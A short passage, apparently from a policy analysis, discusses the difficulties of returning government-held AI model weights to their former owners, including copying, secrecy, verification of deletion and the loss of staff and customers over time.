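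Weights are harder to give back because they are easy to copy. The government could return a model to its former owner and keep using its own copy, and the owner would have little way to check. The owner might also get back a model it could not legally sell, because the improvements made at the laboratory were still secret. A right to buy back the weights would therefore need to come with a declassification decision and an outside inspector to confirm that the government had deleted its copies or paid for a license to keep them.

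The former owners would also need people. After ten years, most of the original researchers would have left or gone to work for the laboratory's operator, and the company's customers would have found other suppliers. A buy-back right with a short deadline, perhaps two or three years, would be worth much more to the owners than one they could use in 2037.
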